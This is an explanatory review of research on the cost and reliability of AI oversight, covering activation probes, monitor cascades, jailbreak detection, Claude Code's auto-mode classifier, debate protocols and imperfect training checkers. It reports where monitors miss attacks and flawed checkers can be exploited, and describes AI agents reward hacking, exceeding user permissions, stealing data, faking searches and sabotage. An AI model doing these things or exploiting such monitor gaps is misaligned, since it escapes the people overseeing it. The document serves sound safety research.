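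A probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations to answer the user. In the Anthropic study *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Only someone who can read the model's activations can use a probe, which rules out most outside auditors.

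McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how much accuracy a developer loses by using probes instead of language-model monitors. They trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of these conversations. The best language-model monitor detected 55% but used around a million times as much computation. Neither is accurate enough to be the only safeguard. However, the probes detected far more at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable in a first stage because a false alarm there wastes only some computation.

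McKenzie and colleagues then built a cascade that sent the cases with the least decisive probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor, the cascade ranked cases as well as that monitor did alone, while using it on only 40% of them. The cascade did almost as well as their strongest monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, with much less computation. They measured both accuracy and computation on labelled conversations.

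Probes can also react to words instead of meaning. One of McKenzie and colleagues' probes classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted "emergency".

### Inputs unlike the training data

A probe is trained on examples its developer collected, which differ from what users send. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters at Google. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. They tested the probes on prompts of up to a million tokens, on conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. In the hardest test, another model had rewritten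 each attack as part of a story.

The table compares a simple probe, the probe they selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor.

| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
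| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless short coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so one harmful request buried in a million tokens of code barely changes the average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This nearly solved the problem of long inputs without any long training examples. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

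Taking the maximum score can cause false positives on long prompts, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. In a cascade, the strong model would then have to read all of those flagged prompts.

Even with the better design, the selected probe missed twice as many of the story attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and nearly twice as many of the multi-turn ones. People who want to misuse a model can choose their wording, so these rows probably predict performance against them better than the row for short attacks. The problem also occurs outside security. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one collection of mathematics problems and tested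 on another put a random pair of positive and negative cases in the right order only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It treats inputs below the lower threshold as harmless, flags those above the upper one without further checks, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It can do better than Flash because the probe flags some attacks that Flash would have missed. The cascade still has a ceiling on the share of attacks it can catch, which is now the share that score above the lower threshold.

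Kramár and colleagues measured detection for each monitor separately. For the cascade, they plot a single error figure in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so the curve does not show how many attacks are missed in exchange for the saving. They report that the cascade misses fewer attacks than the language model alone, but warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

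### Savings and misses in deployed systems

Cunningham and colleagues' system protects Claude models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an early version, the first stage was a small language model that cost a third as much to run as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the second stage's cost as 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 per exchange, about 77% of which is for screening. The final version uses a probe as the first stage and escalates 5.5%, so the cost falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Cunningham and colleagues report the same saving.

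They also report a 40-fold saving in compute compared with running a single classifier on everything, but the cascade accounts for only part of that. Switching to a newer, more efficient second-stage model had by itself cut compute to a third.

Anthropic paid people to attack the system to test whether it had become worse at detecting attacks. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability. Attackers had found five in 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe, and two in 226,000 on the single classifier. The system that used the least computation had the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to show that it is the safest. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from such attacks, a cascade of probe and classifier let fewer attacks through than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation.

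The study measured only compute costs and flags on real traffic. During December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original version of these classifiers. The study did not count the harmful exchanges that the probe scored too low to escalate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the misses at each stage of a different cascade, a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may run a command without asking the user. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the command, the same model reviews it again and reasons before answering. The input is nearly the same in both stages, so the second stage reads almost all of it from the cache.

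| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions beyond the user's permission missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage caught 93.4% of the 52 unauthorised actions, but the second stage then approved about one in nine of the actions caught. The careful second stage therefore missed more than the fast first stage, and better screening alone would have raised detection by only a few points. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. The rates are uncertain because there were only 52 cases, but they measure lost detection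 directly on real behaviour.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, later attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that giving the classifier more context about the code it protects reduced the share of these attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Human review is therefore not always the stronger stage of a cascade. The decline also supports using cascades, since a reviewer who sees only a few flagged cases is less likely to start approving by habit.

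### Fixed rules as a first stage

A developer who cannot read activations can screen with written rules instead, which take even less compute. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents that go rogue during a task, for example by copying passwords to an outside server. Its first stage checks each step against 847 rules for suspicious patterns. If the rules classify a step as safe or unsafe with enough confidence, that classification is final. Otherwise GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, classifies the step.

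The rules settled 74.2% of steps, which reduced the cost per thousand steps from 30 cents to under 8. The saving barely changed when Felicia and colleagues varied the share of rogue runs from 1% to 20%. Their economic analysis counts only money, but their main results show what happened to detection on 216 new runs, half of them rogue:

| | Rules alone | Language model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
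| Rogue runs detected | 86.1% | 95.4% | 75.9% |
| Clean runs flagged | 77.8% | 5.6% | 44.4% |
| Detections made within three steps of the first violation | 23% | 89% | 40% |

The cascade missed 26 of the 108 rogue runs, while the language model alone missed 5. The cascade also raised eight times as many false alarms. At about 13 steps per run, having the language model read all 216 runs would cost roughly 80 cents, so the cascade saved about 60 cents.

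The saving came from letting the rules give final verdicts, which they were not good enough to do. Auto mode's first stage, by contrast, can clear an action on its own but cannot block one without a second check. Rules can also seem much better than they are when tested on runs generated from the same templates that guided their writing. These rules flagged only 18.6% of clean runs from those templates, but 77.8% of new clean runs.

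### When bad cases are common

A cascade saves a lot of money only if most runs are harmless, and some kinds of misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, can be too common for that. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task, for example by copying a remembered solution when the instructions say to work it out. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open-weight models on three common agent tests. If half of all runs involve reward hacking and a probe catches 90% of those, the strong model has to read at least 45% of runs, and the saving shrinks from 48-fold to about twofold.

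At such rates, a probe is more useful by itself than as a filter. Goodfire compared the models' average activations on simple examples of code and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. Some unrelated texts also activate this direction strongly, including a passage about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests. Goodfire suggests using probes to pause training runs during a hack and to find broken tests that encourage cheating.

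Goodfire says its probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's reasoning, and that using a second language model as the judge is too expensive at this scale. Its summary gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or price to support these claims. Goodfire sells tools for reading models' internals, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

### Three replies to the ceiling

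The main objection to cascades is that the strong model cannot catch problems in outputs it never receives. Defenders of cascades have three replies, but putting any of them into practice uses up some of the money saved.

One option is to set the first threshold low, so that almost anything suspicious is escalated. If escalating 10% of cases instead of 2% raised the first stage's detection rate from 90% to 97%, the cascade in the worked example would catch 92% of bad cases at a cost of 0.101, still only about a tenth of the cost of using the strong model alone. Auto mode's first stage works this way, and Cunningham and colleagues set their early first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

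The compute a low threshold requires depends on the false alarm rate in use, which can be far above the developer's target. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, set four kinds of probe to flag 5% of harmless responses. The probes flagged 10% to 19% of new harmless responses, while two monitors that read the text flagged about 6%. At 19%, a cascade uses almost four times the compute its developer planned.

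Repeated checks add to the problem. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if a monitor has an independent 5% chance of flagging each harmless step, it will flag 64% of harmless 20-step runs. If every flag sends the whole run to the strong model, most of the saving is lost.

A low threshold also helps only if bad cases score higher than most harmless ones. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe scored the bad attempt higher in 92% of random pairs of one bad and one harmless attempt. Yet at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 bad cases, because some harmless attempts had the highest scores. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion. The test was also strict, because it counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt among ten triggered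 the probe. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% of bad cases at the same 5% target.

Defenders also propose random audits, in which the strong model reads a sample of the cases that the first stage did not flag. OpenAI includes a 5% random sample in its four-layer monitoring system. Audits catch few bad cases themselves, but they are meant to estimate how many the first stage misses. This estimate requires a large sample when bad cases are rare.

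Suppose a developer has 10 million cases, of which 1,000 are bad, and the first stage catches 900 of them and escalates 2% of all cases. To audit 1% of the rest, the strong model must read 98,000 more cases, which raises the total cost by almost half. The sample will contain about one of the 100 missed cases. If it contains none, the developer can be 95% confident only that the first stage missed fewer than about 300 bad cases, so its detection rate might be as low as 75%.

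*Who Drifted* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested how well sampling reveals a change in an evaluation system. When a costly judge read a fixed 20% of cases, half of the test runs ended without an alarm. That fell to 28% of runs when the judge read 30% of cases, and to 2% when it read all of them. The change was designed to be hard to notice, but the failures that a cheap detector is likely to miss are also hard to notice.

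The remaining reply is to use several detectors that work in different ways and escalate a case if any of them flags it. Two detectors that each catch 90% of bad cases together catch 99% if their misses are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same cases. Using both at most doubles the compute in the worked example, to 0.042.

Some evidence suggests that probes and language models make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging a probe's score with a language model's improved the result even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

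Both studies measured this on fixed sets of examples, but an attacker who knows about both detectors can keep trying new wordings until one gets past them. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt. A strong second stage does not remove this weakness, since language-model monitors can miss things in a long record.

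## The case that tight budgets hide failures

A monitor that misses a harmful case leaves no record of the miss, so a developer who cuts the oversight budget sees the savings immediately but may never see the additional misses. Critics of small budgets give three reasons why these misses don't show up in the usual statistics. Harmful cases are too rare to move an average, a system that benefits from being misjudged does not produce typical cases, and training reinforces whatever a poor judge approves.

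### Rare events

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 trajectories, of which 100 are harmful, and detects 90% of the harmful ones. The developer then switches to a cheaper monitor that detects only 60%. Misses rise from 10 to 40, but accuracy, the share of all trajectories classified correctly, falls only from 99.999% to 99.996%, ignoring false alarms.

The premises of this argument are that harmful cases are a tiny share of all activity and that the developer relies on a figure that counts every case equally. Reporting the detection rate addresses the second premise, but measuring that rate requires harmful cases, and a random sample of 10,000 of these trajectories would contain only one on average. The better monitor would miss nothing in such a sample about 90% of the time and the worse one about 67% of the time, so the test would often fail to tell them apart.

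In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic make the same argument about testing models before release. They point out that a model may answer safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They concede that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about one in ten.

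### Cases chosen to be misjudged

A curve of accuracy against inference budget shows an average over the cases in a test. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of task equally often. A judge with a large budget wrongly approves 1% of the bad work of every kind. A judge with a small budget does as well on 99 kinds but wrongly approves 80% of the bad work of the remaining kind. Its average is 1.8%, so the two judges look almost equally good on the curve. But if the agent produces bad work only of that remaining kind, the small-budget judge approves 80% of it and the large-budget judge approves 1%.

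The premises are that a judge errs more often on some kinds of work than on others, and that bad work can become concentrated where the judge errs most often. This concentration can happen without a scheming model, because training that rewards the judge's approval also favours work that the judge overrates.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) states that, for models trained to resist manipulated inputs, a score such as 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. Early privacy studies had the same problem. They reported how often, on average, an attacker could tell whether a record had been in the training data, which underestimated the risk. Later studies looked at the unusual records that were most exposed.

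A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Debate training is meant to keep the agent's share of wrong actions below some bound, but the remaining errors may be exactly the ones human judges cannot catch, and together they may amount to a plan. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each error does the worst possible harm, and ask how many bad actions sabotage would take.

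Suppose sabotage takes 30 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the developer resets it. At an error rate of 1%, the agent takes about 10 bad actions, too few for sabotage. If a judge with a smaller inference budget lets the rate rise to 3%, the agent takes about 30 and sabotage becomes possible, although the share of correct actions has fallen only from 99% to 97%.

In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) asked a strong model to judge in a single call whether an attempt to replicate a research paper met a long list of requirements. On one submission, the judge wrongly accepted 15% of the unmet requirements in ordinary conditions and 41% in adversarially selected cases, though the underlying work was the same.

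Their results also complicate the case against small budgets. On a list of 116 requirements, giving a single judge call more tokens left its agreement with human experts at about 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dividing the list among several calls with the same total budget raised agreement to 0.79. On another submission, dividing the list cut wrong acceptances in selected cases from 30% to 4%. The single judge had too much to decide at once, and a developer who only raised its budget would have spent more without fixing that. Dividing the work helped much less with code, where the judge could check each part separately.

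### What judge accuracy leaves out

Most debate experiments report judge accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure of whether a protocol makes models honest. OpenTrust, their example of a judge who believes whatever the model says, scores well only when the model has nothing to gain by lying.

They also object to the usual comparison with consultancy, in which researchers assign the lone adviser the wrong answer half the time. If judges do better with debate, that may only be because they hear both sides, while in half the consultancy cases they hear just the wrong one.

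Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares two runs on the same question. In one, the model argues for the true answer, and *p*ₜ is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other, the model argues for the false answer, and *p*𝒻 is the probability the judge gives to the false one. The agent score difference is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒻.

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. A positive difference means the model gets a higher reward for telling the truth, and zero means it gets the same reward for lying. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes either answer with probability 1.

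Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with a weak model as the judge and stronger ones as debaters and advisers. To avoid infinite values, they used a different scoring rule, under which the measure equals 2(*p*ₜ − *p*𝒻) and runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 when the judge decided alone, 1.23 when it heard a single argument, and only 0.28 to 0.37 when it could question a lone adviser. Questioning the adviser took more computation than giving the judge no help, and it made lying more rewarding.

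The experiment uses models that lie when told to, so its results may not apply well to models that lie for their own reasons. The agent score difference is an average, so it can obscure a few questions on which lying scores better than telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the worst values, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might let an AI copy itself out of the developer's control.

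### Errors that training repeats

Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer during training does more harm than rejecting a right one. This follows from a common training method in which the model writes several answers to a question, an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. If the checker approves the right answer and one of the wrong ones, the average reward is 0.5 and training promotes both equally. If the checker rejects all four, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong rejection can do some harm, because training makes a right answer less likely if the checker rejects it and approves another. But the model gets no reward for repeating a rejected answer, while it is rewarded each time it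 repeats a wrong answer that the checker approves.

A small error can grow only if the checker consistently approves the same kind of wrong answer and the model produces that kind often enough for training to reinforce it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) links this to budgets: a leading model may be too expensive to use as a checker, which makes smaller models and fixed rules attractive even though their errors may follow patterns.

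Checkers that use little compute approve many wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, although nearly everything it flagged was wrong. Public tests for code flagged 82% to 91% of the wrong programs.

Egashira and colleagues studied how such errors develop by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker for decimal sums and training two small models with it. One version approved any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like a program and invent its output, and it lost nearly all its ability to add. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final scores of 0.6% with this checker and 85.6% with a perfect one. Another version rejected every correct answer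 in English. One of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, but later than it would have otherwise.

The error rate before training did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues also compared a checker that approved near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that approved them on one side only. The one-sided checker approved fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse models. Total collapse was possible even when the checker initially approved very few wrong answers. A developer who compared checkers by their accuracy on a fixed test set could therefore choose the more harmful one.

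Gupta and Joshi report a similar trend with a model as the judge. When a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

The argument fails for errors that follow no pattern. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a checker that errs at random. Let *J* be the share of right answers it approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves. In their model, the share *p* of wrong answers changes over time according to

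d*p*/d*t* = −η(*J*/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the rewards. Whenever *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, and a less accurate checker only slows this down. When *J* is negative, they take over. A checker that approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has *J* = 0.4, so training with it still works in theory.

Random wrong approvals may be no worse than random wrong rejections. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a checker that wrongly approved 50% and wrongly rejected 5% led to a peak test score of 0.878, and swapping the two rates gave 0.896. With rates of 50% and 15%, the checker with more wrong approvals led to the higher score, 0.886 compared with 0.860. The study does not conclude from these differences that either error is generally preferable. Based on other experiments, however, Gupta and Joshi report that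 wrong approvals are slightly worse at equal *J*.

Some systematic errors also do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to program, checking their work with either a standard set of about three tests per task or a longer set of about 105. The short set inflated the rewards by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the suspect approvals went to programs that were wrong. Yet the share of such approvals did not grow, and the models trained with the longer set did only 0.20 points better on new tasks. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

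Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies they cover used Qwen models. It shows that a low-compute checker can be unsafe to train with even if it rarely errs, but not that such checkers usually cause collapse.

### Audits, costs and coverage

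Defenders of small budgets reply that audits can estimate how many failures go undetected, which mainly answers the rare-event argument. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later observed. Their worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the observed rate was 35.2.

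For very rare failures, they suggest stratified sampling, which means checking more of the cases that seem likely to be bad and adjusting the estimate to account for this. Suppose the cheaper monitor in the opening example has missed 40 harmful trajectories, and 30 of them are among the 10,000 most suspicious trajectories it didn't flag. An auditor who reads 5,000 of those 10,000 at random will find about 15 and can estimate that the group contains about 30. A random sample of 5,000 from everything the monitor passed would probably contain none of the 40. But even with stratified sampling, the auditor will almost certainly not find the other 10, because they look harmless.

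Audits give only a partial answer to the training argument. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and could predict fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs, so a developer could fix those tests before training on them. That works for a fixed set of tests, but a judge's errors may change as the model learns. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a cascade with random audits during training, but warns that the more expensive judge's accuracy on the answers it receives may differ from its average and may drift as the models adapt. Audits also do not settle the selection argument, because the auditor may be weak on the same cases that the monitor misses.

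Another reply is that some errors do more damage than others. Suppose the cheaper monitor saves one cent per trajectory, or $10,000 per million, and misses 30 additional harmful trajectories in that million. The saving is worthwhile if a miss does less than about $333 of damage on average. This reply answers the rare-event argument where mistakes are minor and reversible, but not the selection argument, because a system that can choose where to fail may choose the cases where failure does the most damage. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human judges catch severe errors more often than mild ones, but their safety case does not rely on this.

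Since wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections, one answer to the training argument is that a developer can choose a checker that rejects when in doubt. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics are right in at least 99% of their approvals and still approve 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they approve only 35% to 58% of correct answers, so caution there loses much of the training signal.

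Money saved on each check can also pay for wider coverage. If the developer can afford to run the monitor that detects 90% on only 60% of trajectories, it catches 54 of the 100 harmful ones, provided they are spread evenly. The monitor that detects 60% catches 60 if it reads every trajectory. This is a strong answer to the rare-event argument, since the cheaper monitor misses fewer cases in total. It also answers part of the selection argument, because harmful activity that nobody monitors goes undetected. The cheaper monitor may still have its own weak spots, which wider coverage does not remove.

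In training, the budget saved on routine checks can go toward occasional checks by a trusted source. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker at every tenth step rescued most runs that would otherwise have stopped improving. Runs heading for collapse needed it at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the pattern that fooled the routine checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model graded itself except on 20% of the problems, for which the researchers supplied correct labels. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

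## Whether more rounds and more fact checks improve debate verdicts

In the theorems on debate, the judge needs to check very little because a capable opponent has already searched for flaws. Since 2023, several groups have tested how well real judges decide when a debate runs longer or when they can have more facts checked. Most of these judges were language models. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could count wrong verdicts.

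### Early results on rounds

Human judges sometimes stop too soon. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged debates between skilled human debaters about a story the judges had not read. In 25% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, and in another 8% the judge had stopped right after changing sides. More rounds would not have fixed every mistake, since in 46% of them the honest debater had made poor use of the evidence in the story.

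Model judges gained less from longer debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also used stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time. In a test of up to six rounds, model judges did best after one or two, and a weaker judge got worse after two. Stronger debaters helped more than longer debates did. Judges became more accurate when debaters drafted several versions of each speech and used the most persuasive, but less accurate when lone consultants did the same.

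Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 on nine tasks, including some where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Neither the number of turns nor choosing the most persuasive of several drafts had much effect. Stronger debater models raised judge accuracy, but by less than in the earlier study. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but on those where the judge saw everything, it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

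*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives a full cost-accuracy curve for a small model judging the safety of other models' replies. The accuracy score measures agreement with the benchmark's labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Rounds | Agreement | Cost of 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | about $4.13 |
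| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the improvement. The small decline after three rounds could be noise, but nothing suggests that a fourth or fifth round was worth the extra compute.

### One critique or a full debate

Elasky and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what the later rounds contribute. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, answered each one. A second copy of that model, the critic, accepted or disputed the answer and gave reasons. In a full debate, the proposer and critic then exchanged two rounds of speeches. A weaker model, given the full problem and answer, judged whether the answer was correct.

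Their main measure is macro-F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it assigns a case to that class. Macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. In the Opus experiment, a judge that approved everything would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

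The table gives the scores from the group's online summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The last column is the share of cases in which the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 96.3% |
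| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 86.6% |

Debate beat consultancy by about 14 points with the larger Qwen pair, 14 with Gemini and 16 with Opus. The puzzle results are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. Their 95% intervals run from 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. The other two pairs showed no measurable gain, and there was enough data to rule out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

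For the three pairs that gained, a single critique did as well as a full debate. In the weakest pair, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the judge's error rate only fell from 22.6% to 22.4%. The speeches mostly made this judge more likely to approve.

The speeches were also expensive. Excluding the cost of the original answer, a verdict from the larger Qwen pair cost 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with a full debate. With the Opus pair, the costs were $0.76 and $1.55.

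Extra text alone does not explain the gains. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, the score rose by an insignificant 2 points for the larger Qwen pair and fell by almost 6 for the smaller. The critic gave the judge reasons to reject answers. With the larger Qwen pair, wrongly approved answers fell from 16.0% of all cases after consultancy to 8.7% after debate, while wrongly rejected ones stayed at about 3.5%.

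### When a critique helps

In all five pairs, checking an answer was easier than producing one. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but told right answers from wrong ones 76% to 91% of the time. Two pairs still gained nothing from debate, so a general advantage in checking is not enough to make debate useful.

Elasky and colleagues instead propose two conditions. One is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone. Calculated from the published counts, the larger Qwen critic's own verdicts have a macro-F1 of about 0.86, while its judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the answer. The critic led by less than one point in the smaller Qwen pair and was slightly behind in the gpt-oss pair, so the judges in those pairs had little or nothing to gain from the critic.

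The other condition is that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and note whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairs that gained, the judge usually had, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of these cases after consultancy, but in only 31% after a full debate and 16% after a single critique. When there was a critic, it mostly summarised the two sides.

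In one of the programming problems, a critique helped the judge catch a wrong program. The task is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program treated *s* as too small only if it was less than *n*, although the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. When the larger Qwen pair's judge saw the answer alone, it repeated the examples from the problem statement, tried one trivial case and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge rederived it and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, a case neither debater had run. The smallest sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so no such tree exists, and the judge rejected the program.

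On one problem given to the gpt-oss pair, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic named this input in its last speech but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of checks that attributed to the program a special rule for 0, which the code does not contain. It approved the program with a stated confidence of 99%. The extra round produced the decisive objection, but this did not change the verdict because the judge never traced the code's execution.

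The evidence for the two conditions is weaker than the examples suggest. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairs, so the results cannot show which one matters. Nobody has compared Claude Opus's reading of the transcripts with a person's. The online summary also reports that judges tend to follow the critic even when it is wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Cases the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges adopting the verdict of a better classifier. If so, a critic that deliberately argued for a bad answer could easily get it approved.

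### How much depends on the judge

Debate's 14-point gain on code is partly due to a weak consultancy baseline. The instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and build its own test, so it rejected many correct programs when it heard only one side. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. In the gpt-oss pair, the same simplification lowered the score in all four formats, by 2 to 7 points. Part of that drop may come from formatting errors, which became more common in this judge's verdicts.

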